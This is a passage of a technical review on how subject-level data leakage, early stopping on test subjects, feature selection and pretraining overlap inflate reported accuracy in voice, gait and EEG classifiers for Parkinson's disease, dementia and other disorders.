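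In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) reanalyzed the 32-person voice dataset. Their main model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of its features and drops the least useful ones. They first compared a procedure common in published studies, which splits the records at random, with a stricter one that keeps each person's records on the same side of the split. The AUROC was 0.892 with the random split and 0.780 with the stricter one.

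Besides grouping the data differently, the stricter procedure in this comparison gave errors on the rarer healthy controls more weight in training and used five-fold cross-validation instead of repeated 70/30 splits. To isolate the effect of grouping, Datta and Miranda Soberanis ran a second comparison with the same model, weighting and number of folds on both sides. They divided the subjects in ten different ways, after checking that the software produced a new division each time. Splitting by record gave an AUROC of 0.892, and splitting by subject gave 0.693.

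The difference between the two unrounded scores was 0.200. To estimate its uncertainty, they repeatedly drew 32 people at random from the 32 in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference using all the recordings of the people drawn. The 95% interval ran from 0.087 to 0.330. The grouping alone therefore raised the score substantially, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

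Datta and Miranda Soberanis also trained a random forest on the subject-wise folds of the first comparison, in case the elastic net was too simple to find a pattern that holds for new people. The random forest reached 0.829, above the elastic net's subject-wise score of 0.780 but below its record-wise score of 0.892. The scores varied so much between folds that the improvement may be due to chance. They did not test the random forest record-wise, where it would probably have scored above 0.892, since flexible models are better at memorising people. Its own gap could therefore be larger than these figures suggest. A more flexible model can describe the 32 voices in more detail, but it can't make up for the dataset's lack of variety.

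### What eight healthy controls can establish

The AUROC compares patients with controls, so its precision depends on the size of the smaller group. If every person counts equally, each of the eight controls is in one eighth of the comparisons, so moving one control from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by 0.125. That is more than the drop from 0.892 to 0.780.

Specificity has the same problem. A classifier that wrongly flags 31% of healthy people would still clear all eight controls about one time in 20, because 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. A perfect result on eight controls therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate that would make the test useless for screening.

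With five-fold cross-validation, each test set contains only one or two controls. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis calculated the AUROC separately in each fold and averaged the results, the difference between the two kinds of split was 0.175, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.371, which includes zero. They reasonably consider the pooled calculation more reliable, but the contrast between the two calculations shows how much the result depends on a few people.

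They describe the published voice results as inflated but not spurious, because the AUROC on new people stays between about 0.69 and 0.78. That reading is reasonable, but eight controls are too few to establish how well the model would work on healthy people in general.

*Toward Interpretable Voice-Based Parkinson's Disease Screening* (2026) reports similar results on datasets of 31 and 80 people. When each person's recordings were all kept in either the training set or the test set, the average of sensitivity and specificity was about 0.79 to 0.85 for every method compared. Its authors think this could support a first check before a clinical examination, but not a diagnosis.

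### Predicting severity in new patients

The telemonitoring dataset contains only patients, and the task is to predict each patient's total on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale, on which higher scores mean worse symptoms. Studies of such predictions usually report R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true score for record i, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average true score in the test set. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0.

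R² is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the mean score for every patient. This is possible because R² here is not the square of a number, despite its name. Suppose two patients have true scores of 20 and 40. Predicting 30 for both gives squared errors of 100 each and an R² of 0. Predicting 35 and 25 gives squared errors of 225 each, so R² is 1 − 450/200 = −1.25.

In the audit, R² fell from 0.105 when Datta and Miranda Soberanis split the records at random to −0.037 when they held out whole patients. The model's squared errors on new patients were thus about 4% larger than those from always guessing the test patients' average. A model can't know that average in advance, so even guessing the training average usually gives an R² slightly below zero. A value this close to zero means the model has no useful skill, not that it is systematically wrong. In a further check with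 five random divisions of the patients, the model was off by 9.12 points on average, compared with 8.91 for guessing the training average.

The random forest did much worse on new patients, with an R² of −0.483. A flexible model can learn which severity scores go with particular combinations of age and voice among the training patients. When a new patient has a similar combination but a different severity, the model will probably make a confident but wrong prediction. The elastic net is less flexible, so its predictions stay closer to the average.

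Age had the largest influence on the elastic net's predictions. Since age distinguishes patients but hardly changes over their recordings, Datta and Miranda Soberanis infer that the record-wise model had mostly learned to identify the patients. An elastic net is linear, so it can't assign a separate severity to each of the 42 patients' ages, but it can fit whatever relation between age and severity these patients happen to show, which may not hold for others.

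The record-wise R² of 0.105 doesn't measure how well the model would work for home monitoring either, since measuring that requires a time-ordered split. A fair test would also check whether the model predicts later severity better than the patient's last known score does.

### Deep networks

Most of the models in these comparisons are not deep networks. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used random forests, Tougui and colleagues added support vector machines, and Datta and Miranda Soberanis ruled out deep learning because their datasets were small. Deep networks are more common in the wider field. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* (2025) reviewed 69 voice studies, of which 29 used deep networks and 12 combined them with older methods. The median best accuracy was above 90% for every type of model.

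The closest recent comparison for deep networks involves forecasting a walking signal rather than diagnosing disease. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) used force sensors under the feet of 165 people, 93 of them with Parkinson's disease. Each model receives 1.28 seconds of signal and predicts a 0.32-second stretch shortly afterwards. The table gives the squared error divided by the variance of the training signal, so lower values are better.

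| Model | Random windows | Separate blocks of the same recordings | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (ridge) | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.246 |
| Simple neural network | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |

The GRU, a network that reads a signal step by step and keeps a running summary, has the lowest error when windows are split at random but the highest of the three neural networks on new people. A researcher who relied on the random split would have chosen the wrong network for new patients.

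In the middle column, training and test signals do not overlap. Overlap accounts for less than a quarter of the rise in the GRU's error from random windows to new people. Subramanian also tested 54 people who had several recordings. When the training data included a different recording of the same person, the GRU's error on an unseen recording was 0.156, compared with 0.218 without one. The task has no diagnosis to recall, so the network must have benefited from learning how that person walks.

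*Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same database for diagnosis, mostly with conventional classifiers. Accuracy was 96.7% for single gait cycles, 93.4% for whole recordings, and 84.8% in the subject-independent test. The first two figures come from different classifiers, so the data split may not be the only reason for the drop.

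For speech, the closest evidence on deep networks comes from depression detection. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) compares several networks on speakers seen in training and on new speakers, while controlling the size of the training set. Every type of network scored substantially lower on new speakers, and larger networks did not reduce the gap. Keeping all segments of a recording on the same side of the train-test split did not prevent the drop.

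*A Pilot Study of VGGish-CNN as a Model* (2026) uses a deep network to detect Parkinson's disease from voice. It divides whole recordings among the training, validation and test sets before cutting them up. This is only a partial precaution because, as the paper acknowledges, recordings from one participant could still end up in different sets. *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (2026) defines fixed folds with no shared speakers. Each test set has six patients and six controls, so misclassifying one person lowers a fold's accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

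In *Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson's Disease* (2026), three deep networks had average AUROCs above 0.93 on people held out of training. However, confounds other than identity can remain after data are split by subject. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) used a different gait dataset and reached an AUROC of 0.955 on new people by using only their recruitment site, with no information about how they walked.

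## Alzheimer's disease and psychiatric disorders from EEG

An EEG measures small voltage differences between points on the scalp, which arise when many brain cells are active at the same time. When someone rests with closed eyes, the strongest rhythm in the signal is usually alpha, at 8 to 13 cycles a second over the back of the head. Alzheimer's disease tends to slow and weaken this rhythm. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) cites an expert panel that considers this change a possible marker of the disease. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable marker for depression or chronic stress.

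Two seconds of signal contain about 20 alpha cycles, so even a short segment can show the rhythm. Cutting recordings into short segments also gives every example the fixed size that common network designs require. But segments of one recording also share many features unrelated to disease. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) lists slow signal drifts, changes in the contact between electrode and skin, and the brain's background state.

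### EEG as a fingerprint

People also differ in skull thickness, brain anatomy and resting rhythms. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small filters along the signal, picked the right person out of 40 with 62.6% accuracy, compared with 2.5% by chance.

Some of this information lies in the background beneath the rhythms. The power of an EEG falls as frequency rises, and how steeply it falls varies from person to person. Lin and colleagues describe the power P at frequency f as

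$$\log_{10} P(f) = b - \chi \log_{10} f + \sum_n G_n(f)$$

where b is the overall level, χ is the steepness of the fall, and each G is a bump that a rhythm such as alpha adds. They removed the background, which is the part described by b and χ, and passed the altered recordings through three large networks. A simple classifier then tried to recognise people from each network's output. Its accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points for two of the networks but did not measurably change for the third, so the background is only one of the things that identify a person.

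Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, compared identifying people with diagnosing them, using the same recordings from 50 people, some with Parkinson's disease. The participants received a series of stimuli in which an occasional one differed from the rest. The researchers trained one type of network to identify the person, detect Parkinson's disease, and tell the two kinds of stimulus apart. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

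With segments split at random, the network identified the person each segment came from with an F1 of 98.6%, slightly above its 98.4% for Parkinson's disease, even though identification had 50 possible answers and diagnosis had two. The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses among people, as in the mPower check, and the score for "Parkinson's disease" was still 98.2%. On new people, the score was 67.7% with the real diagnoses and 49.6% with the shuffled ones.

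They also compared the two splits on other datasets:

| What the network predicts | People | F1, random segments | F1, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of stimulus | 50 | 65% | 64% |
| Parkinson's disease or healthy, same recordings | 50 | 98% | 68% |
| Parkinson's disease or healthy | 149 | 99% | 60% |
| Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or healthy | 88 | 98% | 48% |

In the first row, each person contributes segments with both labels, and the score hardly drops on new people. In the other rows, each person has only one label.

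Part of the 98.6% score for identifying people may come from the recording session, because the training and test segments share the same electrode placement. But Ugail and colleagues' classifier still recognised people 199 days later, so some of the identifying features last. Recognising a person is easier than diagnosing one because the network only has to match a segment to others from the same person. To diagnose a new patient, it has to find something shared by patients with different skulls and resting rhythms, and each patient provides only one example.

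### The Alzheimer's experiment

The experiment by Brookshire and colleagues included 98 people, 49 with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 with only memory complaints. Each group had 18 men and 31 women. Dementia specialists at a memory clinic in California had assessed the participants using examinations, cognitive tests, medical history and laboratory results, but not the EEG.

The researchers used a published convolutional network unchanged. Its four convolutional layers respond to progressively longer stretches of signal, and two small layers then combine the results into a diagnosis. The researchers trained the network for 70 passes through the training data and did not tune any settings. They tested it by cross-validation, once with segments split at random and once with all of a person's segments kept together.

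Accuracy was 99.8% with the random split (95% interval 99.1 to 100.0) and 53.0% on new people (43.1 to 64.8), where guessing gives 50%. With the random split, the network came close to its final accuracy within the first 15 passes. On new people, accuracy stayed low throughout, so stopping training earlier would not have helped.

SPARK Neuro, which develops diagnostic aids for neurodegenerative disease, paid for the study and employed eight of its ten authors. The company could benefit if other groups' EEG classifiers turned out to be worse than reported. However, the university researchers Wang, Li and colleagues found a similar drop with a different network and different patients, so the conflict of interest is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

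### Why 53% does not rule out a signal of dementia

The patients' average age was 73.9, against 63.9 in the comparison group. If ages in each group follow a bell curve with the spread that the paper reports, the rule "anyone over 67 has dementia" would classify about 70% of these people correctly. EEG changes with age, so a network could have beaten 53% on new people by detecting age alone, and the age difference can't explain why the figure is so low. If the network had reached 70%, nobody could have said whether it was detecting dementia or age. The 53% figure suggests that the network learned almost nothing that carries over to new people, including how to detect their age.

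The way the network trained may explain this. Holding out whole people prevents a network from classifying test segments by recognising who they came from, but Wang, Li and colleagues point out that the network can still learn to recognise the people in the training set. Once it classifies nearly every training segment correctly by recognising about 88 people, learning a fainter pattern that patients share would barely improve its training results. The researchers took no steps against this because they wanted to compare the two splits rather than build the best classifier.

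Some patients may also have had another form of dementia, because the clinic categorized them by symptoms and did not consider the cause of the disease. The estimate is imprecise because each test set had only nine or ten people. Its interval extends to almost 65%, which would be a weak but real signal. The experiment shows that the 99.8% result is no evidence of how well the network would do on new patients, but it tests only one network on one small group.

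### Dementia in new people: results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies use the 88-person dataset in the last row of the table, which contains 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy people. The average age is 66.4 in the Alzheimer's group and 67.9 in the healthy group, so age can't explain a classifier's success in telling these two groups apart.

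Lin and colleagues did this with all of each test person's data kept out of training. They averaged each model's output over a person's recording before classifying that person. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Four networks trained only on this dataset reached 77% to 79%, and three networks first trained on large collections of other EEG recordings reached 75% to 81%. A simple classifier using 101 standard measures of the EEG rhythms reached 59%.

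*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (Barmpas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same 65 people. A small network trained from scratch reached 71%. Six pretrained networks reached 66% to 73% when the researchers adjusted all the weights, and 53% to 77% when they trained only a final classifier. The two studies give good evidence of a signal, but they do not independently confirm each other because they share participants. One misclassified person changes the balanced accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

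*LEAD* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures, from a network pretrained on data from 4,646 people and tested on five other datasets. The network classifies segments of each person's recording, and the majority label becomes that person's diagnosis. In the paper's example, a model that gets 80 of every person's 100 segments right diagnoses everyone correctly. Another model gets every segment right for eight people but only 49 of 100 for two others, so it is nearly 90% accurate on segments but only 80% accurate on people. Because the goal is to diagnose people, training penalises errors in a person's average output as well as errors on single segments.

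Wang, Huang and colleagues tested LEAD on the 88-person dataset by leaving out one person at a time. It correctly classified 34 of the 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, all 29 healthy people, and 19 of the 23 with frontotemporal dementia. In their main test, with repeated splits, the F1 score was 94%, but reaching it required combining resting recordings with recordings made under flashing light. The score was 52% with resting recordings alone and 59% with flashing-light recordings alone. They do not know why the combination helps so much, but suggest that more varied segments make it harder for the network to rely on recognising people. If so, combining recordings would be a useful way to train such networks, but the size of the jump is a reason to wait for other groups to repeat the result.

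On three datasets with far shorter recordings, LEAD classified everyone correctly. Several simpler networks did the same on two of these datasets, but not on the third, which has only 23 people. The researchers warn against concluding that the problem is solved, because the datasets are small and experts had selected clean recordings.

Results are much weaker for mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that does not yet prevent independent living. LEAD's F1 score was 66% on a dataset of 189 people who were healthy, had mild cognitive impairment or had Alzheimer's disease. It correctly classified 91% of the healthy people but labelled 40% of the mildly impaired as healthy and 40% of the Alzheimer's patients as mildly impaired. Barmpas and colleagues also tried to identify carriers of ApoE-ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, among 79 people aged 50 to 63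 without dementia, but every model performed at chance.

### Depression, schizophrenia and stress

For depression, Ugail and colleagues' classifier still had an AUROC of 0.959 on new people. For schizophrenia, *The Necessity of Leave One Subject Out (LOSO) Cross Validation* (2021) reports 85% accuracy on new people with clean recordings. It also reports that ordinary cross-validation, which ignores who the segments come from, gave misleading results on a deliberately corrupted version of the data.

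EEG classifiers failed more clearly at detecting chronic stress. The dataset had 70 recordings from 17 people, who rated their own stress on a questionnaire. An earlier study, with recordings of the same people in both training and test data, had reached a balanced accuracy of 90% on the best of four random splits and 67% on the worst. When Lin and colleagues held out whole people, three pretrained networks scored between 43% and 50%, and five other models between 48% and 55%. None of the eight did much better than guessing. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a weak signal, but enough to show that the earlier 90% is not evidence of one.

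*A Unified Deep Learning-Based Pipeline for Subject-Independent Five-Class EEG Classification* (2026) looks more encouraging because its four networks sorted new people into healthy, Alzheimer's disease, depression, Parkinson's disease and epilepsy with 73% to 84% accuracy. However, the 144 people came from several public datasets. If the disorders came largely from different datasets, a network could do well by recognising the equipment or recording procedure, much as the recruitment site alone predicted Parkinson's disease in the gait data.

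### Pretrained models and the people they have already seen

Many of the newest results use EEG foundation models. Researchers first train these networks on large amounts of unlabelled EEG, often by hiding pieces of the signal and having the network fill them in, and then adapt them to a task with a smaller labelled dataset. One model, REVE, was trained on about 60,000 hours of EEG from 25,000 people.

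Pretraining does not remove the fingerprint. Lin and colleagues turned each segment into a vector of features and measured how much of the variation between segments was variation between people:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_s n_s\,\lVert \bar{f}_s - \bar{f}\rVert^2}{\text{total variation}}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of segments from person s, $\bar{f}_s$ is that person's average feature vector, and $\bar{f}$ is the average over all segments. For three models on four datasets, the share was 13 to 89 times as large as for random features. Adapting the models to a task raised it in all 12 combinations, by 10 to 63 percentage points.

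In datasets where each person had recordings with both labels, such as rest and mental arithmetic, removing the differences between people from the features could improve accuracy. This does not work for diagnosis, because the difference between the average patient and the average healthy person is itself a difference between people and would be removed too.

Pretraining also sometimes includes unlabelled recordings from the same people whom researchers later hold out when they adapt the model. According to *NOMAD-EEG* (2026), three widely used models were pretrained on the Temple University Hospital EEG collection, which is also the source of several standard test datasets. REVE's developers removed some of the test recordings before pretraining. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found data derived from the Temple collection in the pretraining of five of the six models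 it compared.

Without labels, a model can't learn which diagnosis belongs to which person, so it can't recall diagnoses in the test. It may still represent signals better for people in its training data than for new people. The test would then be slightly too easy, because the training data includes signals from the people tested but won't include any from future patients.

The situation is different if the pretraining used labels. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) reports examples with and without them. LaBraM was probably pretrained on signals from ten test subjects, but without their labels. BIOT had trained on labelled seizures from most of the people in the test, which is ordinary data leakage.

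*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves a result out of its overall comparisons if the model's pretraining data directly overlap with the test dataset. *Brain4FMs* (2026) chooses datasets to limit overlap but still reports results where some may remain.

To measure the effect of contamination directly, researchers would pretrain the same model twice, with and without the test people's recordings, and compare its diagnoses. The existing evidence is less direct. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) studies models that forecast how a measurement will continue. It describes the effect in its setting as small and warns that this is not a general rule. Contamination should matter more in forecasting than in diagnosis, because a model pretrained on the whole series has already seen the values it is asked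 to forecast.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Self-Supervised Learning for Label-Efficient Sleep Staging* (2025), pretraining on a different dataset worked at least as well as pretraining on the one that supplied the test recordings. Pretraining on data from the same equipment and population was therefore no great advantage, though this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining on data from the test subjects themselves.

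Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, provide a rough upper limit. They compared pretrained networks with copies that had random weights, keeping both fixed and training only a small classifier on top. On clinical tasks, pretraining raised Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) by 0.105 on average, or about five percentage points of accuracy when two groups are equally large. The gain fell below 0.01 when both classifiers also received standard measures such as the power spectrum.

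That gain includes any benefit from having seen the test people, so this benefit is unlikely to be much more than five points on average. In the experiment by Brookshire and colleagues, sharing labelled segments between training and test data raised accuracy by 47 points.

The benchmark by Barmpas and colleagues tests genetic risk on 79 people from a dataset that Wang, Huang and colleagues list among LEAD's pretraining data. That pretraining rewards the network for giving segments from the same person similar features. If the benchmark used that version of LEAD, the model had already learned to tell these people apart, but it still could not identify the carriers of the genetic risk among them.

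## How a test on unseen patients can still mislead

Keeping all of a person's recordings on one side of the split prevents a network from being tested on someone whose diagnosis it learned in training. The test subjects can still influence the result in other ways, such as when researchers use their recordings to decide how long to train the network. In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 networks to measure how much such choices affect the results.

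### Five ways to test the same networks

The networks had three tasks. The first was to tell 40 people with Parkinson's disease from 41 healthy people. The second was to sort the 88 people in the previous section's dataset into Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy. The third came from research on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands. In this task, 106 healthy people opened and closed their left or right fist, or only imagined doing so, and the network had to identify which of these four actions the person was performing or imagining. Everyone did all four, so a network could not get the answer by recognising the person.

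The researchers trained four convolutional networks (ShallowConvNet, EEGNet, DeepConvNet and T-ResNet), each for up to 100 passes through the data. After every pass, they measured the network's loss on a validation set. If the loss had not improved for 15 passes, they stopped training and restored the best version. This method, called early stopping, is a common way to keep a network from memorising its training data.

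The table shows the five schemes for the Alzheimer's task.

| Scheme | Test set | Set that decides when to stop | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random segments | a tenth of all segments | the test set | 10 |
| Groups of people | about nine people | the test set | 10 |
| One person at a time | one person | the test set | 88 |
| Nested groups | about nine people | about eight other people | 100 |
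| Nested, one person at a time | one person | one other person | 7,656 |

The last scheme pairs every test person with each of the 87 others in turn, so it accounts for nearly all of the 100,000 networks. The first three schemes use the test set to decide when to stop training. Del Pup and colleagues kept this flaw on purpose because published studies often have it.

The next table gives the median F1 score over the test sets for the two disease tasks.

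| Task | Network | Random segments | Groups of people | Nested groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | ShallowConvNet | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Parkinson's | EEGNet | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Parkinson's | DeepConvNet | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Parkinson's | T-ResNet | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Alzheimer's | ShallowConvNet | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Alzheimer's | EEGNet | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Alzheimer's | DeepConvNet | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
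| Alzheimer's | T-ResNet | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Splitting by person causes the largest drop in scores, as in the earlier EEG studies. In the fist task, scores fell much less, from 0.48–0.65 with random segments to 0.45–0.54 with nested groups.

The results also became far less stable. ShallowConvNet scored almost the same on every test set of random segments, but when the test sets were groups of people, the best and worst in the disease tasks often differed by more than 30 percentage points of balanced accuracy. The results also changed when the researchers repeated the whole procedure on the Parkinson's task with five random seeds, which determine how people are assigned to groups, the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. DeepConvNet's median balanced accuracy ranged from 53% to 74% without nesting and from 53% to 65% with it, so a study that reports a single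 run could have published any of these figures.

### How early stopping leaks information

Suppose a network classifies 40% of a test patient's segments correctly after 10 training passes, 90% after 20 and 35% after 30. If the software uses this patient to decide when to stop training, it will probably keep the version from pass 20, and the study will report about 90%. The software has then used the patient's diagnosis to choose among versions of the network, even though none of the patient's segments were in the training set. Clinicians don't know a new patient's diagnosis in advance, so they can't use it to choose the version that happens to suit that patient.

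In general, write $\hat{L}_t$ for the loss measured on the test people after pass t. It differs from the loss on the whole population because these few people are not typical. Choosing the pass with the lowest measured loss gives, on average, a result at least as good as that of any pass fixed beforehand:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_t \hat{L}_t\big] \le \min_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{L}_t\big]$$

The same happens when researchers use the test set to choose between designs or settings. Baygin and colleagues calculate the effect for 50 models that are all truly 86% accurate, each tested on 200 cases. If their scores vary independently, the best of the 50 will score 91.2% on average. Successive versions of one network resemble each other, so 100 passes give fewer independent chances of a high score than 100 separate models would.

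The best training pass depends more on individual peculiarities when the test set has fewer people. The leak should therefore be worst when the test set is one person, and Del Pup and colleagues found large drops in accuracy in this case when they used another person's data to decide when to stop training. For each person, they calculated the share of segments that the network classified correctly. In the Alzheimer's task, the median share fell from 88% to about 63% for ShallowConvNet and from 91% to about 52% for DeepConvNet. In the Parkinson's task, it fell from 99% to about 88% and from 100% to about 82%, respectively.

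A smaller training set can't explain these drops, because the nested networks trained on one fewer person. It may explain part of the smaller drops seen when people were held out in groups, where nesting reduces the training set from about 90% of the people to about 81%.

The leak also changed which network looked best. Without nesting, DeepConvNet had the highest median in the Parkinson's task and EEGNet in the Alzheimer's task. With nesting, ShallowConvNet had the highest in both. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that larger networks gain more from the leak. ShallowConvNet, which the paper calls the smallest network, has the fewest layers, but in the Alzheimer's task it has about 35,000 parameters and EEGNet has about 2,100. Nesting still lowered EEGNet's median more than ShallowConvNet's in both disease tasks.

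### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation prevents this leak by using different people for choosing and for testing. With 88 people in ten groups, the version used by Del Pup and colleagues works as follows:

1. Set aside one group of about nine people as the test set.
2. Divide the remaining 79 or so into ten parts. Train on nine of them and use the tenth to decide when to stop.
3. Score the finished network on the test group.
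4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each of the ten parts has decided when to stop once, which gives ten scores for the test group.
5. Repeat everything with each of the other groups as the test set.

Researchers choosing settings use the inner division differently. They compare the candidate settings on the inner parts, retrain the model with the best ones on everyone outside the test group, and test it once. With ten outer groups, five inner parts and 20 candidates, this takes 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 training runs, according to Baygin and colleagues. They add that the inner division must also keep all of each person's data in one part. Otherwise, it will favour settings that help the model recognise individuals. The outer score would still be fair, but the model it measures would be badly chosen.

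A simpler remedy is to set aside one extra group to decide when to stop training. This is sound if the researchers choose the group beforehand, but the choice can change the score greatly. In the disease tasks, the nested scores for a single test person sometimes ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, although the training sets differed by only one person. If the researchers had waited to see the scores and then picked the stopping person who gave the best result for each test person, DeepConvNet's median would have been 100% for Parkinson's disease and 99% in the Alzheimer's task. Del Pup and colleagues prevent such selection by reporting the results for all the inner divisions.

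Their own procedure was not completely nested. They chose each network's learning rate, which sets the size of its training adjustments, by comparing validation scores from the nested scheme. People tested in one round are in validation sets in other rounds, so everyone's data could have influenced that choice. The effect is probably small because they chose only one learning rate per network and task and used it in all five schemes.

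To check which scheme gives the better estimate, each estimate was compared with the accuracy on a further tenth of the people, who had been set aside. The nested estimate was closer in 10 of 12 combinations of task and network, but by at most 2.4 points. In the disease tasks, it was still off by five to nine points on average. Nesting removes a bias, but it can't make a handful of people representative of all future patients.

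### Choosing features and normalising before the split

Many classifiers use selected measurements, such as the strength of certain rhythms at certain electrodes. If researchers choose the measurements that best separate patients from controls in the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, the test subjects' diagnoses have already influenced the model.

Baygin and colleagues illustrate how feature selection can inflate accuracy with 60 invented cases, half of them labelled positive at random, and 10,000 features of pure noise. With so many features, some match the labels by luck. Selecting features on all 60 cases before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while repeating the selection inside each training set gives 51.7%.

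The Parkinson's audit by Datta and Miranda Soberanis shows the same effect in real data. Besides voice recordings, they analysed blood samples from 40 patients and 19 controls, each with 22,277 measurements of gene activity. Each person gave one sample, so a model could not match a test sample to another from the same person. They selected the 50 measurements that differed most between patients and controls. The AUROC was 0.998 when they used all 59 people to select the measurements and 0.711 when they used only the training people. Selecting the 50 most variable measurements, without looking at the diagnoses, gave an AUROC of about 0.5 either way.

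Normalising can leak information too, though usually less. It rescales each feature, typically by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If researchers calculate these from everyone's data, the test subjects' data affect the scaling. In a constructed example with four small batches of recordings that differ strongly, Baygin and colleagues get 88.3% this way and 82.5% when they calculate the scaling from the training data alone. Scaling each recording by its own mean and spread avoids the problem because it uses no data from other people, and it works equally well for a new patient's recording.

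### Counting people instead of segments

Another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues has 15 patients and 15 controls, with 20 EEG segments from each person. When tested on one held-out person at a time, the classifier labels 426 of the 600 segments correctly, or 71.0%. Accuracy for individual people ranges from 50% to 95%.

If the 600 segments were independent, the standard error would be

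$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{600}} \approx 1.85 \text{ percentage points}$$

which gives a 95% interval of 67.4% to 74.6%. The alternative is to resample people, as Datta and Miranda Soberanis did with the voice data, here drawing 15 patients and 15 controls each time. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 67.2% to 74.8%.

The two intervals are almost identical only because the invented people hardly differ in how hard they are to classify. If the classifier had the same 71% chance of getting any segment right, luck alone would give the individual scores a standard deviation of about 10.1 points, close to the 10.9 in the example. Knowing that the classifier got one of a person's segments right therefore barely helps predict whether it got that person's other segments right.

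In real patients, whether a segment is classified correctly depends heavily on whose it is. The Alzheimer's dataset has about 196 segments per person, so chance alone would make accuracy vary between people with a standard deviation of only about three percentage points. But when Del Pup and colleagues tested ShallowConvNet on one person at a time without nesting, it classified fewer than 49% of segments correctly for a quarter of the people and more than 97% for another quarter.

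With the correlation of 0.6 from the earlier calculation, the 600 segments would count as about 48 independent ones, and the interval around 71% would run from roughly 58% to 84%. Resampling people would also widen the interval here, and it doesn't require knowing the correlation. An interval that treats segments as independent would become much narrower if the same recordings were cut into 6,000 shorter segments, even though the study would still have 30 people.

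Even resampling people leaves out some uncertainty, because the trained networks stay fixed. A new study would also train on different people, and the five runs of DeepConvNet suggest that this can affect the results.

The scores from different rounds of cross-validation are not independent either, since the rounds share most of their training data. Baygin and colleagues describe a comparison of two models over 50 rounds, where one is better by 2.5 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.00006. A common correction adds a term for the shared data:

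$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{R} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, s is its standard deviation, R is the number of rounds, and the n's are the sizes of the test and training sets. With a test-to-training ratio of 1 to 9, p rises to 0.09, so the apparent advantage could easily be due to chance.

### From segments to a verdict on each patient

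Doctors need one answer per patient, which a classifier can give by majority vote over the patient's segments. In the example with 30 people, the vote is right for 29 and tied for one, although only 71% of the segments are classified correctly. The accuracy per patient is less certain than the accuracy per segment, because 29 right answers out of 30 give a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to almost 100%.

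Some of these majority-vote results could also easily change with new segments. The classifier got 11 of 20 segments right for each of two people, one patient and one control. If its true accuracy for such a person is 55%, it would get a majority right in a new set of 20 segments only about 59% of the time.

Voting helps when errors are scattered across people, but not when they are concentrated in a few people, as in the earlier example from the LEAD paper. Real EEG results fall in between. Researchers must also set the share of segments needed for a diagnosis without looking at the test subjects, or it becomes another choice that leaks information.

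How a study averages scores across people can be just as misleading. Suppose a network classifies 95% of segments correctly for each of 50 people and 10% for each of another 38. The median score is 95%, but the mean is 58%. This is one reason ShallowConvNet's median in the Alzheimer's task was 88% when the test set was one person but 58% when it was a group, even though both schemes leaked.

### One person at a time or larger groups

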